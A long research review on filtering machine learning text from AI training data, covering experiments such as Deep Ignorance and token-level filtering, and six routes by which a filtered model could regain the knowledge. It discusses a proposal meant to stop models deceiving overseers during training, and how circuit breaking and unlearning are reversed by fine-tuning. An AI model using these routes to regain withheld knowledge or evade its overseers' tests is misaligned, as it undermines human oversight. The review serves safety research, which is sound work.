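# Recovering withheld machine learning knowledge through retrieval, tool use and in-context learning

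## What would be withheld, and how could a model get it back?

Data filtering means removing chosen texts from an AI model's training data. Developers routinely filter out pornography and other unwanted web pages, and researchers have tried filtering out text that could help someone build a biological weapon. One proposal would extend filtering to machine learning by leaving out the field's papers, textbooks, forum posts and research code. A model trained without them (an ML-filtered model) ought to be poor at machine learning research, and so less able to speed up the development of its successors.

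Current models supplement what they learned in training by searching the web, reading papers, running programs and consulting other models, and any of these could restore the missing knowledge. How well withholding knowledge works therefore depends on the difference between what a model knows and what it can look up.

### Knowledge in the weights and text in the context

The engineers' primer *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting how it will continue, a skill that a neural network learns from very large amounts of writing. The network is made of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text, a program measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Bengio,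 Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the first stage, pre-training, as weeks or months of work in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process billions or trillions of examples. Post-training then refines the model on smaller and more carefully chosen material. Fine-tuning is further training of this sort, aimed at a particular subject or task. The finished model has no built-in collection of texts to consult, so whatever it knows without being told is stored in its weights.

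Using the model afterwards does not change its weights. The model receives a sequence of tokens, its context, and computes a continuation. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines the context window as the hard limit on the length of that sequence, and adds that the useful length is often much smaller because reasoning gets worse as the context fills up. Within the limit, a model can learn a new fact or task from what it reads, which researchers call in-context learning.

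In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called knowledge in the weights a "hazy recollection" of the training text and likened the context to working memory. Karpathy said that a model answering questions about a book from its weights will be roughly right, but will do much better with the chapter in its context. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, which learned from 15 trillion tokens, has about 0.07 bits of storage in its weights per training token. Each token in the context takes up 320 kilobytes of temporary memory, about 35 million times as much. This comparison of storage space is little evidence about understanding (a token on its own carries perhaps 17 bits), but it suggests why a model can quote a page in its context and garble one from its training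 text.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) ran controlled experiments with invented datasets. They gave pretrained models the same information either in context or through fine-tuning, then asked questions that required the models to generalise from it. The models generally used the information more flexibly when it was in context, though there were exceptions. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to limit a model through its training data. However, these models had ordinary pretraining, and an ML-filtered model would have less background knowledge to draw on, so the result only partly carries over.

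Retrieval means fetching documents, from the web or a stored collection, into the context. Tools are outside programs that a model can call, such as a browser or a code interpreter. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". Such an agent keeps file paths and web links and loads a document when it needs one, so it doesn't have to hold a whole literature in its context. It also writes notes to a file that it can reread after its context has been cleared. This lets it accumulate knowledge over days without any change to its weights.

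### Millidge's proposal

In a 2023 blog post, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued for removing machine learning text from training data to make it harder for a model to deceive its overseers. To fool them during training, he argued, a model would have to know that it is an AI in training, how the training algorithm works, roughly what architecture it has, which behaviour its overseers hope to see, how a test differs from real use, and how researchers inspect a model's internals. He thought a model could hardly work all this out from unrelated text, so developers should leave out the documents that explain it.

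The crudest version of the proposal removes LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and other hubs of AI safety discussion, along with the machine learning sections of the preprint site arXiv. Millidge guessed that the two forums and the arXiv sections would account for about 80% of the offending material, but he gave no count to support the figure. When a reader objected that deleting whole sites was too blunt, he agreed that narrower versions were possible and suggested that existing language models could rank the most dangerous documents.

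Millidge also answered four objections. The first was that some safety plans rely on AI systems to do safety research, and those systems would need the literature. He proposed training a model without it, screening the resulting model, and only then fine-tuning a trusted model on the research under close watch, with the exact test protocols still withheld. The second was that removing machine learning papers might weaken a model's general reasoning. He said he would be surprised if the forums, at least, mattered much, and that developers should otherwise accept the loss. He was most dismissive of the third, that good training data is running out, because the forums are a tiny fraction of a trillion-token dataset and developers already discard good text for legal reasons. The fourth was that a superintelligent model would infer whatever was missing. He conceded that this might be true, but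 said that nobody knew and that the measure would take little effort.

Later evidence gives the second reply some support. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, 9.30% of the pretraining data, and trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the rest. It averaged 0.48 on seven general benchmarks, compared with 0.49 for the model trained on unfiltered data. None of the benchmarks tested programming, where the loss of machine learning code seems most likely to lower scores.

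Capping a model's ability to do AI research is a different aim from Millidge's, though the same deletion serves both. His 80% refers to text about how models work inside and how people check them. Research skill also comes from textbooks, software manuals and code repositories, which would remain after the deletion of two forums and some arXiv sections. A deceptive model that has to search for how its overseers test it leaves a record they can read, but a model's literature search wouldn't look suspicious because it is an ordinary part of doing research.

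### Withholding, refusal and unlearning

Developers have other, much more common ways to keep knowledge from users. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights, where a cleverly worded prompt or a little fine-tuning can reach it. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge from the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. The paper says this is because training does not store a subject in one place that an engineer could cut out. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also treats unlearning as quick to undo and filtering as more durable.

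Machine learning may be a fairly good candidate for filtering because it is an entire field. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the work so far suggests removing a whole scientific or engineering domain lasts better than removing a niche topic or a habit such as toxicity. The same survey lists an unsolved problem, which is whether an unwanted capability can still emerge from the harmless data that a filter lets through. This question is pressing for machine learning because so much of the field consists of mathematics and programming that no one would think of removing.

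### One task, four kinds of knowledge

Suppose that someone asks an ML-filtered model to improve the optimiser of a small language model. The optimiser is the algorithm that turns each measured error into a change in the weights. In its plainest form it computes the gradient *g*, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and steps the other way:

θ_new = θ_old − η*g*

Here θ stands for all the weights, and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. A better optimiser reaches the same error with less computation.

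The task first calls for facts and results. The recipe that Glarou and Jaggi used for their models, which had between 113 million and about a billion weights, is a typical example of what a researcher would know in 2026. They trained most of the weight matrices with Muon, a recent optimiser that treats each matrix as a whole, and the remaining weights with AdamW, an older one that scales each weight's step by a running record of its past gradients. They stopped at about 20 tokens of text per weight, following a published rule for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computing. An ML-filtered model would have learned none of this. Facts are the easiest kind of knowledge to withhold, and probably also the easiest to give back, because the model could read the whole recipe in a minute.

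The second kind of withheld knowledge is procedures and code. Tice and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.0003 over the first 1% of training steps, then lowered it along a cosine curve to 0.000012, with about 4.2 million tokens in every step. Glarou and Jaggi used a scaling scheme that let them tune the learning rate once and reuse it for four model sizes. Mistakes in such settings seldom produce an error message. The model just trains badly, and a newcomer testing a new optimiser may blame it for a fault in the schedule. Much of this knowledge exists only in code and configuration files.

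Another kind of withheld knowledge is judgement about which experiments to run and how to interpret them. If a new optimiser beats AdamW by 3% on the smallest model, a researcher has to ask whether AdamW's learning rate was equally well tuned, and whether the gain exceeds the difference between two runs that vary only in their random starting point. Glarou and Jaggi took such precautions when they compared how well their models resisted fine-tuning. They gave the attacker the best learning rate and schedule for each model and averaged over three runs. People learn these habits from many papers and from their own failures, so pasting in one document will not supply them. But models that have read the whole literature are not reliably good at this either, which limits how much judgement filtering can remove. R&D World reported on a 2026 trial in which agents tackled the questions of unpublished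 machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results, and the study's coauthors could not decide whether creativity, judgement or "epistemic lock-in" was to blame.

The last kind is the large body of general mathematics and programming that would remain. The step rule above goes back to Cauchy in 1847, numerical analysts were adding momentum to it in the 1960s, and the main matrix operation in Muon comes from ordinary linear algebra. An ML-filtered model could know all three, but it wouldn't know that combining them works well on neural networks.

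*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from computer science on whether a model could work out withheld knowledge by reasoning. The study used unlearning to suppress a classic algorithm in three models of 4 to 12 billion weights, then gave them programming problems that needed it, along with a code interpreter. Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms never reappeared in any model. Those that did were mostly simple and included none of the six hardest. With a step-by-step explanation in plain language, the average success rate of the two models that reason at length before answering rose from 30% and 35% to about 73%. Traces of the algorithms may have survived the unlearning, which would make the models seem better at reinvention than they are, while much larger models might reinvent more. Even so, the models were much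 better at using an explained idea than at inventing it, and looking things up would close that gap.

### The routes back

An ML-filtered model could recover the missing knowledge in at least six ways. The first five work through the context and do not change the weights.

The simplest way for a model to get withheld knowledge back is for a user to paste in a paper or a textbook chapter. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could use safety methods for censorship, states that information absent from pretraining can appear in a model's answers only through later training or added context. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experiment on biological weapons knowledge, models trained on filtered data could still use information supplied in context.

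A model that can search does not need a user to supply the missing knowledge. A model that does not know the word "Muon" cannot look it up, but it can search for faster ways to train a neural network, and the results will probably include the word.

Software and code repositories contain procedures that work even if the user doesn't understand them. Tice and colleagues trained their models with GPT-NeoX, a public library that contains the code for a full training run. An agent that installs such a library gets working optimisers and example settings that other people have already tuned, without having to read any papers.

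Experiments can replace some of the literature. Glarou and Jaggi trained their smallest model, which has 113 million weights, on a single graphics chip. At 20 tokens per weight and the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, one run takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is roughly an hour at the speed Tice and colleagues reached on comparable hardware, or a few hours allowing for the lower efficiency of small models. An agent with a modest budget could therefore compare dozens of optimisers, though it might spend much of that budget on ideas already ruled out in the literature.

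Another AI model may be the most convenient source. Anthropic describes agents that hand a question to a second agent and get back a summary of one or two thousand tokens. If the second model is unfiltered, it can explain Muon, write the training code and criticise the experiment plan, giving the first model advice fitted to its task. Many capable unfiltered models have open weights, so anyone can download them and run them outside their developer's control.

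Further training is the only route that changes the model's weights. It requires access to them, which the developer always has and everyone has once the weights are open. In medicine, Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model of about a billion weights needed only some 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, the length of a novel, to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one, although predicting articles is very different from practising medicine. For models of proteins, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also reports that reversing a filter takes relatively few resources. Millidge's plan for trusted research assistants also uses further training, done by the developer.

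### No direct test

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that tests these routes directly by training a capable model without machine learning text and then measuring how well it does AI research, with or without tools. The filtered model of Tice and colleagues comes closest. Their blocklist rejected any document containing words such as "transformer" or "LLM", and its most frequent triggers were mainly technical machine learning terms. But they were studying whether training on text about AI affects a model's behaviour. They measured how often the model chose the misaligned action in written scenarios, which fell from 45% to 31% with filtering, and did not test its ability to do AI research.

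Cost explains much of the gap. Zhao and colleagues turned to unlearning because they judged training a "clean" model prohibitively expensive, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as costly, error-prone and slow to give results. A run like that of Tice and colleagues costs about $35,000, which many research groups could afford. But they say that models of that size cannot use tools or reason over long contexts, so experiments on them could not show whether looking things up makes up for what was filtered out. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

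## Can a model use expert text from a field removed from its training?

The closest published test comes from biology. In August 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published *Deep Ignorance*, a paper on language models they had trained without text relevant to biological weapons. They asked the models questions with and without a scientific abstract that contained the answer. They report that the filtered models did badly from memory but almost as well as an unfiltered model when the abstract was in the context. How far this result applies to machine learning depends on what the filter removed and how hard the questions were.

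### What the filter removed

All the models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from ordinary web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a final stage called annealing, mixed more web pages with scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and examples of instructions. Every model had the same architecture and training schedule, so the data should account for any large difference in their scores.

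To build a blocklist, the team had a language model extract specialist terms from about 15,000 papers that experts had marked as close to dangerous knowledge. They kept 6,178 terms that occurred disproportionately often in those papers. A program then searched about 410 million web documents and flagged any that contained two or more of the terms. This search took little compute but was imprecise. On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant ones, but between 42% and 56% of what it flagged was harmless, depending on the test set. The team therefore trained a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents. Both stages together added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

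The team compared two versions of the filter. The strong one skipped the classifier and deleted everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the finishing stage. The weak one did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the finishing stage, where it deleted 4.96%. The team filled that gap with flagged documents that the classifier had passed, so that the model still trained on plenty of science.

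To find out what the models knew, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-choice questions on the harmless knowledge that surrounds biological weapons. Many of these turned out to be easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, when chance is 25%. The team dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare the options. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a download page for the models, lists these closed-book scores:

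| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
| Weak filter, with circuit breaking | 25.5% | 26.8% | 56.5% |
| Strong filter, with circuit breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% | 52.6% |

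Circuit breaking, applied after training, disrupts a model's processing of a chosen subject. Without it, filtering lowered scores to about chance when the models had to rate each answer separately, and roughly halfway to chance on the multiple-choice questions. General ability barely changed. The weak filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from one reading test, on which scores vary widely across all the models.

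The unfiltered model did not know much biology to begin with, so the fall to chance was fairly small. The team stopped training once the model could answer about half of the original questions, and it scored 43% on the cleaned-up set, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1, a Meta model of similar size. Other work gives some evidence that the effect is real. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic models. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to random guessing.

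### Putting the text back

A year before these experiments, Ilia Shumailov, Jamie Hayes and colleagues argued in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that removing knowledge from a model to prevent misuse is not enough to control what people do with the model. Language models learn from their context, so if a user puts the missing knowledge into the prompt, the model can behave as though it had never lost it. The argument applies even to perfect unlearning, which would leave a model as if it had never trained on the data, so it also applies to filtered models, which never did. The paper concludes that developers would still have to filter the content that passes through the model in use.

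This establishes that a model can regain withheld knowledge from text in its context, but not how much it will regain. That depends on whether the model can understand text on a subject it was not trained on.

To measure this, *Deep Ignorance* used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the expert-marked papers. The questions were meant to be answerable by an expert without the abstract, hard for a non-expert without it, and trivial even for a non-expert with it. In the closed-book version, the model being tested saw only the question and its four options. The open-book version added the abstract.

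The paper shows the scores in a bar chart without the numbers. According to EleutherAI's blog post on *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models scored almost at chance (25%) on the closed-book version and close to the unfiltered model on the open-book version. The filtered models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract. The blog post suggests that a small gap remained between the filtered and unfiltered models because the best answers draw on both the text and the model's prior knowledge.

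A question that a non-expert can answer from one paragraph tests reading comprehension. The machine learning equivalent would be showing a model the abstract of a paper on the optimiser Muon and asking which weights Muon updates. A correct answer would be very weak evidence that the model could tune Muon, or notice that someone had compared it with a badly tuned AdamW.

The questions may have been harder than this description suggests. The prompt asked Claude for a challenging "PhD-level" question that needed deep understanding and solid background knowledge, though it also required the answer to be in the paper. If Claude wrote such questions, the filtered models did more than find a matching phrase. But with four options and a short abstract, the models could probably have answered many of the questions by matching phrases.

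Two features of the test make recovery look easier than it would be in practice. The model always received the right document, without irrelevant or misleading text, whereas a research agent has to find its papers. The filtered models also kept much of their general biology, because the team used general biology papers as examples of text to keep. Far more of an abstract would be unfamiliar to a model trained without the entire field. Vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date, have gaps like this.

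However, these models were poor at using text. Without any post-training, they did not follow users' instructions and often repeated themselves, and they had trained on passages of at most 2,048 tokens, about three pages. Current models can work through whole papers and take notes. A large filtered model would probably gain much more from an abstract than these did, and it could request the rest of the paper. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on interpreting and controlling models, also warns that online retrieval limits what any safeguard applied during training can guarantee.

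*Deep Ignorance* gives two reasons to be less worried by this result. One is that people can use search tools too, so if a model has to look up dangerous information, its user could have looked it up directly, and the model adds little. This is reasonable when the worry is that someone will learn a dangerous fact. It's much less reassuring about AI research, where the worry is that large numbers of agents will do the work faster than people can. Human researchers can already look up any paper on optimisers, but they can't read them all in a week and test the ideas overnight.

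The other remark is that a provider that keeps its weights private could use this weakness by connecting the model to a database of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users. This is similar to Millidge's plan for trusted research assistants, but it puts the literature in the context instead of in fine-tuning data. It only works if filtered models understand the retrieved text well and the provider can control every other source of the same text.

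### Disrupting the reading itself

Circuit breaking was the only measure in the experiment that stopped the models from using the abstracts. It acts on a model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. The developer collects examples of harmful and harmless text and trains small additions to the weights at several layers. The training penalises any change in the activations on harmless text, while on harmful text it pushes them towards a right angle with their original direction, which scrambles the information that later layers would have used. This disruption occurs whenever the model processes the harmful subject, so it works whether the knowledge comes from the weights or the prompt.

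Adding circuit breaking to the strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, from 43.2% to 39.5%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the score fell from 55.9% to 48.0%. A variant that also trains the model to resist attempts to revive the knowledge lowered the MMLU score by about one point and did not lower the HellaSwag score. The experiment did not test circuit breaking on machine learning knowledge, where the side effects could well be worse. If a model's activations are scrambled whenever gradient descent is mentioned, the model might also be worse at helping an engineer with related tasks, such as fitting a curve.

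Circuit breaking is also easy to undo for anyone who has the weights. When the team took an unfiltered model with circuit breaking and fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, it soon regained its biology knowledge. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores. But when the team fine-tuned models on the biology papers and then also supplied the abstracts, no combination of filtering and circuit breaking was an effective defense.

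Without the abstracts, filtering resisted fine-tuning well. The team trained the filtered models on the expert-marked papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The models improved, but they still answered fewer questions correctly than the unfiltered model. It took only 100,000 tokens to undo Glarou and Jaggi's medical filter, but the two teams measured different things. A model can learn to predict medical articles fairly well by picking up their vocabulary and style, but to answer questions about particular viruses, it must have come across the specific facts.

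The conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, published in 2026, acknowledges that 305 million tokens is not many. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more at little extra cost. *Deep Ignorance* says the main obstacle is likely to be getting good data, since the datasets and tests behind its biology questions cost over $200,000 to make. That obstacle hardly exists in machine learning, because the field publishes most of its papers and much of its code for free, already sorted by subject. An attacker would therefore have far more than 305 million tokens to train on.

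### Filtering word by word

A more thorough filter might leave a model unable to understand a subject even with the text in its context. Rathi and Radford built one for medicine and tested it on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. It filters individual tokens instead of whole documents. A classifier labels each token as medical or non-medical using the words on both sides of it, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. One version of the method, loss masking, keeps the medical tokens in the training text but does not train the model to predict them. The other, removal, replaces them with a blank marker.

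Rathi and Radford express the effect as a compute slowdown. They measure how well a filtered model predicts medical articles, then estimate how much computing it would take to train an unfiltered model to the same level:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs for the same medical error

For the largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in step with the size of the model, so the computing grew roughly with the square of the size. On that basis, document filtering left the largest model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million weights, and token removal left it about as good as one with about 20 million. The smallest model they trained had 61 million weights, so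 the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending a trend line well beyond the data and deserves less confidence than the 30-fold figure.

The 7,000-fold slowdown does not measure how much work it takes to teach the model medicine afterwards. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical articles, the model trained with token removal needed about nine times as many tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as the one trained with document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi ran a similar test on a model of about a billion weights and found a ratio of a little over two.

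In closed-book tests, the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but lost nothing noticeable in subjects far from medicine. Rathi and Radford also asked models common health questions and had Claude grade the answers. Token filtering reduced correctness by a factor of ten or more.

### Does a stronger filter weaken reading?

Token removal would probably make expert text harder for a model to use than document filtering would. Document filtering removes articles about catheters, but the word "catheter" will survive in novels and news stories. Token removal takes the word itself out of the training text, so the model has no useful internal representation of it, and part of any passage about catheters would be meaningless to the model.

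In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the filtered models could repeat medical words from a question but almost always misused them. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Simple classifiers trained on the filtered models' activations could separate medical tokens from other tokens nearly as well as classifiers trained on an unfiltered model's activations, but they did poorly at separating neurology from infectious disease. The activations seem to reflect that a word is unfamiliar, but little about what it means.

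However, these tests did not give the models a passage that explained the words. A textbook chapter defines many of its terms, and a capable reader can work out others from context. Models with 1.8 billion weights are not very good at this even when trained on unfiltered data, so their failures are weak evidence of how a model hundreds of times larger would do.

Comparing loss masking with removal would help settle the question. With masking, medical words stay in the model's input throughout training, and Rathi and Radford point out that the model may learn something about them from context. If masked models could answer questions from a medical passage and models trained with removal could not, the cause would be missing vocabulary, not missing facts. No one appears to have published this comparison.

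*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment, but its purpose is to make models rely on the evidence they are given instead of on memory. The researchers train models on text with names and other entities anonymised, then compare them with ordinary models on questions without a text, questions with a text, and questions with retrieval. A study of token removal would need the same three tests. But the researchers also anonymise the questions and passages in the tests, so the models don't have to interpret names they have never seen. An ML-filtered model would have to do so when reading a current paper, which might mention AdamW, Muon and several benchmarks on its first page.

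### Why machine learning may be harder to separate

Biology and medicine are convenient subjects for these experiments because much of their vocabulary is specific to them. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* includes "canarypox virus" and "T4 DNA ligase", which rarely appear outside specialist writing. Many machine learning terms are everyday words, such as "weight", "loss", "layer", "attention" and "training", or come from mathematics, such as "gradient", "regression" and "matrix". A blocklist long enough to catch the whole field would also remove a lot of statistics and engineering text, while a shorter one would miss a lot of machine learning.

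Text that a filter misses can matter more than its volume suggests. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Explanations of machine learning are similarly scattered through programming forums, statistics courses, company blogs and news stories. A classifier that labels individual tokens could catch more of them, but it would have to identify which mentions of a "model" were about machine learning.

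*Deep Ignorance* compares its success with filtering in biology to other teams' attempts to filter out toxic text, which did not reliably make models safer. It suggests that filtering works on precise facts that come from a small share of documents, but not on general tendencies that a model can pick up anywhere. The details of Muon are precise facts, but debugging a training run and deciding whether a 3% gain is real depend on general programming and statistics skills, which a model can learn from text that no machine learning filter would flag.

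A developer could filter out more of a field, but the model would also get worse at neighbouring subjects. Glarou and Jaggi measured how far filtering out medicine raised a model's error on exam questions in medicine, biology and other subjects. In a model of about a billion weights, document filtering raised the error by 1.27 in medicine, 0.44 in biology and 0.03 elsewhere. Token filtering raised it by 3.04, 1.01 and 0.12. With both methods, the error rose about a third as much in biology as in medicine, so token filtering was no better at sparing biology relative to its effect on medicine. Rathi and Radford instead measured the error in predicting the text of articles, and found that token filtering did less harm to biology than document filtering for the same effect on medicine.

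The fields closest to machine learning are programming, statistics and applied mathematics. A developer would want to keep them in the training data because they are among the main reasons people pay for these models, but they are also what a reader needs to follow a machine learning paper. The biology models could probably interpret abstracts about viruses partly because their training still covered cells and proteins. An ML-filtered model whose training still covered linear algebra and Python would have a similar advantage with a paper about Muon.

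## Can a model learn a field from its context when it lacks the basics?

An ML-filtered model would have more to learn from its context than the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did. Before it could use a paper on Muon, it might have to learn from the same context what a transformer is (the type of neural network behind current language models) and why anyone would compare two optimisers. Researchers have tested models with much larger gaps in their knowledge, including one that had never seen a computer program and another that had never seen a word of any language.

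### Recognising a subject and learning a new one

A common account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. During training, a model learns many kinds of text. It then uses the context as evidence about which kind it is reading, and predicts by averaging over all of them, weighting each by how well it explains the context so far.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) mathematically analyses a very simple setting. Every document has one topic, and a topic is a list of probabilities, one for each of *K* words. A program writes a document by drawing each word independently according to its topic's probabilities. The training documents cover *D* topics.

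A model can predict such documents in two ways. It can memorise the *D* lists and use the context to work out which one applies:

P(next word) = Σ P(topic | context) × P(next word | topic)

Or it can forget about the lists and count the words in front of it. If a word has appeared *n* times among the *t* words so far, then

P(next word) = (*n* + 1) / (*t* + *K*)

The added 1 stops the model from ruling out a word just because it hasn't appeared yet.

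Suppose there are only four words, "cell", "court", "goal" and "verse", and the training documents cover two topics. In biology 70% of the words are "cell", in law 70% are "court", and in each topic the other three words make up 10% each. The model is then given a document about football, a topic absent from its training, in which 70% of the words are "goal".

| Document so far | Word to predict | True probability | Memorised topics | Counting |
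|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: 2 words, both "cell" | cell | 70% | 69% | 50% |
| Biology: 100 words, 70 of them "cell" | cell | 70% | 70% | 68% |
| Football: 100 words, 70 of them "goal" | goal | 70% | 10% | 68% |

After two words, the odds of biology over law are 0.7² to 0.1², or 49 to 1, so the memorising model's predictions are already almost right. On football they never improve, because neither of the model's lists gives "goal" more than 10% and more context doesn't change the lists.

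Cagnetta and Christensen compare the methods in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Picking out one of *D* equally likely topics takes log *D* nats of evidence, which is 0.7 nats for two topics and only 13.8 for a million. In the example, each "cell" supplies 1.9 nats in favour of biology over law, so about seven equally informative words would be enough to pick one topic out of a million. Learning a new topic by counting is much slower. With a vocabulary of *K* words and a context of *t* words, the extra error per word is roughly (*K* − 1)/2*t* nats. For a vocabulary of 1,000 words, that is still 0.05 nats after 10,000 words of context, and halving it takes another 10,000.

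Which method a network learns depends on how varied its training data is. Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers on artificial documents with a 64-word vocabulary. With 32 topics, the network memorised them and did worse on a new topic than if it had given every word the same probability. With 8,192 topics, it learned to count and did equally well on old and new topics. Counting is easier to learn here because it requires estimating 64², or 4,096, numbers however many topics there are, while memorising 8,192 topics requires more than half a million. With enough training, though, the network memorises the topics and gets worse at new ones.

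Text from the web covers so many subjects that removing one would hardly affect a model's general ability to learn from context. But an ML-filtered model could no longer rely on recognising machine learning as a subject it learned in training. It might also mistake machine learning for a subject it already knows, and read "attention" or "weight" in the everyday sense. This reasoning treats subjects as unrelated, whereas real subjects overlap. Most of a paper on the Muon optimizer is ordinary English, linear algebra and code, which an ML-filtered model could recognise.

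### A model that had never seen language

In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) tested a model with no background knowledge. They trained a 300-million-parameter transformer on 150 billion bytes of output from small random programs, using a new program for every sequence and no real text. They then froze the weights and gave the model text from Wikipedia.

A model that assigns equal probability to every possible byte needs eight bits to encode each byte of text. After reading a million bytes, this model needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on which of six languages the text was in. It also learned to predict source code, needing 1.54 bits per byte compared with 1.82 for the best of three conventional compression methods. Given 8,192 examples of pairs of three-digit numbers, it picked the larger number 97% of the time when one was half the other,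 and 68% of the time when they differed by a fifteenth.

A model with no relevant background can learn a surprising amount from context, but it learns to predict, which is much less than understanding. After a million bytes, or about 200,000 English words, the model's predictions were still worse than those of ordinary language models. Most of what it had picked up was probably spelling, common words and stock phrases, and it could not have learned to do a textbook's exercises by reading the textbook.

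### Python for a model from 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model that could read but had no knowledge of computers. Talkie has 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The data stops six years before Alan Turing's paper on computable numbers. For comparison, the team built a "modern twin" with the same architecture and training compute. According to its download page, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, the twin trained on 260 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web pages, some of which contain code.

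The team tested Talkie, the twin and several smaller pairs of models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. The context also included other, randomly chosen Python functions as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem, and the team counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt worked.

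The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with size. Even the modern models solved about a quarter of the problems at most, since the team's chart of the scores only goes up to 25%. Every correct program from a vintage model was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

The most impressive solution was to a problem that gave a function for encoding a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and asked for a function to decode it. Talkie copied the encoding line and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues say this suggests that it understands inverse functions. It may well, since people knew about both ciphers and inverses in 1930. But the answer was one character away from a line in the problem, and a model that makes small changes to that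 line 100 times will sometimes be right by luck.

Part of Talkie's weakness comes from the many misread characters in its scanned training text, rather than from its missing background. In controlled experiments, the team found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from such text as from human transcriptions. A simple clean-up raised this to 70%. Talkie also trailed its twin on general tests, although the gap roughly halved when the team dropped questions that made no sense in 1930. The two performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic.

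The test also gave Talkie examples of Python without explaining what a computer was, what a function was for or what the symbols meant. A person from 1930 would surely do better with an introductory textbook than with a few unexplained programs, and it would be useful to know whether Talkie would too. Fine-tuning Talkie on code is a different experiment, because it changes the weights.

Some later knowledge leaked into the training data. The team used a classifier to remove documents containing anachronisms, but an earlier version of Talkie with 7 billion weights could still identify the US president in 1936 and name several New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight version could give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Text like this gets in when a document has the wrong date, or when an old book has a modern introduction. It probably didn't help much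 with Python, given how poor the results were. But it is a bad sign for anyone planning to filter out machine learning, because the filter missed some text even though a publication date is a much clearer criterion than a subject.

Post-training also introduced modern influence. The team used Anthropic's Claude models to grade Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and the smaller version afterwards wrote in the style of list-based web articles. A developer who used an unfiltered model to post-train an ML-filtered one could pass on machine learning knowledge in the same way.

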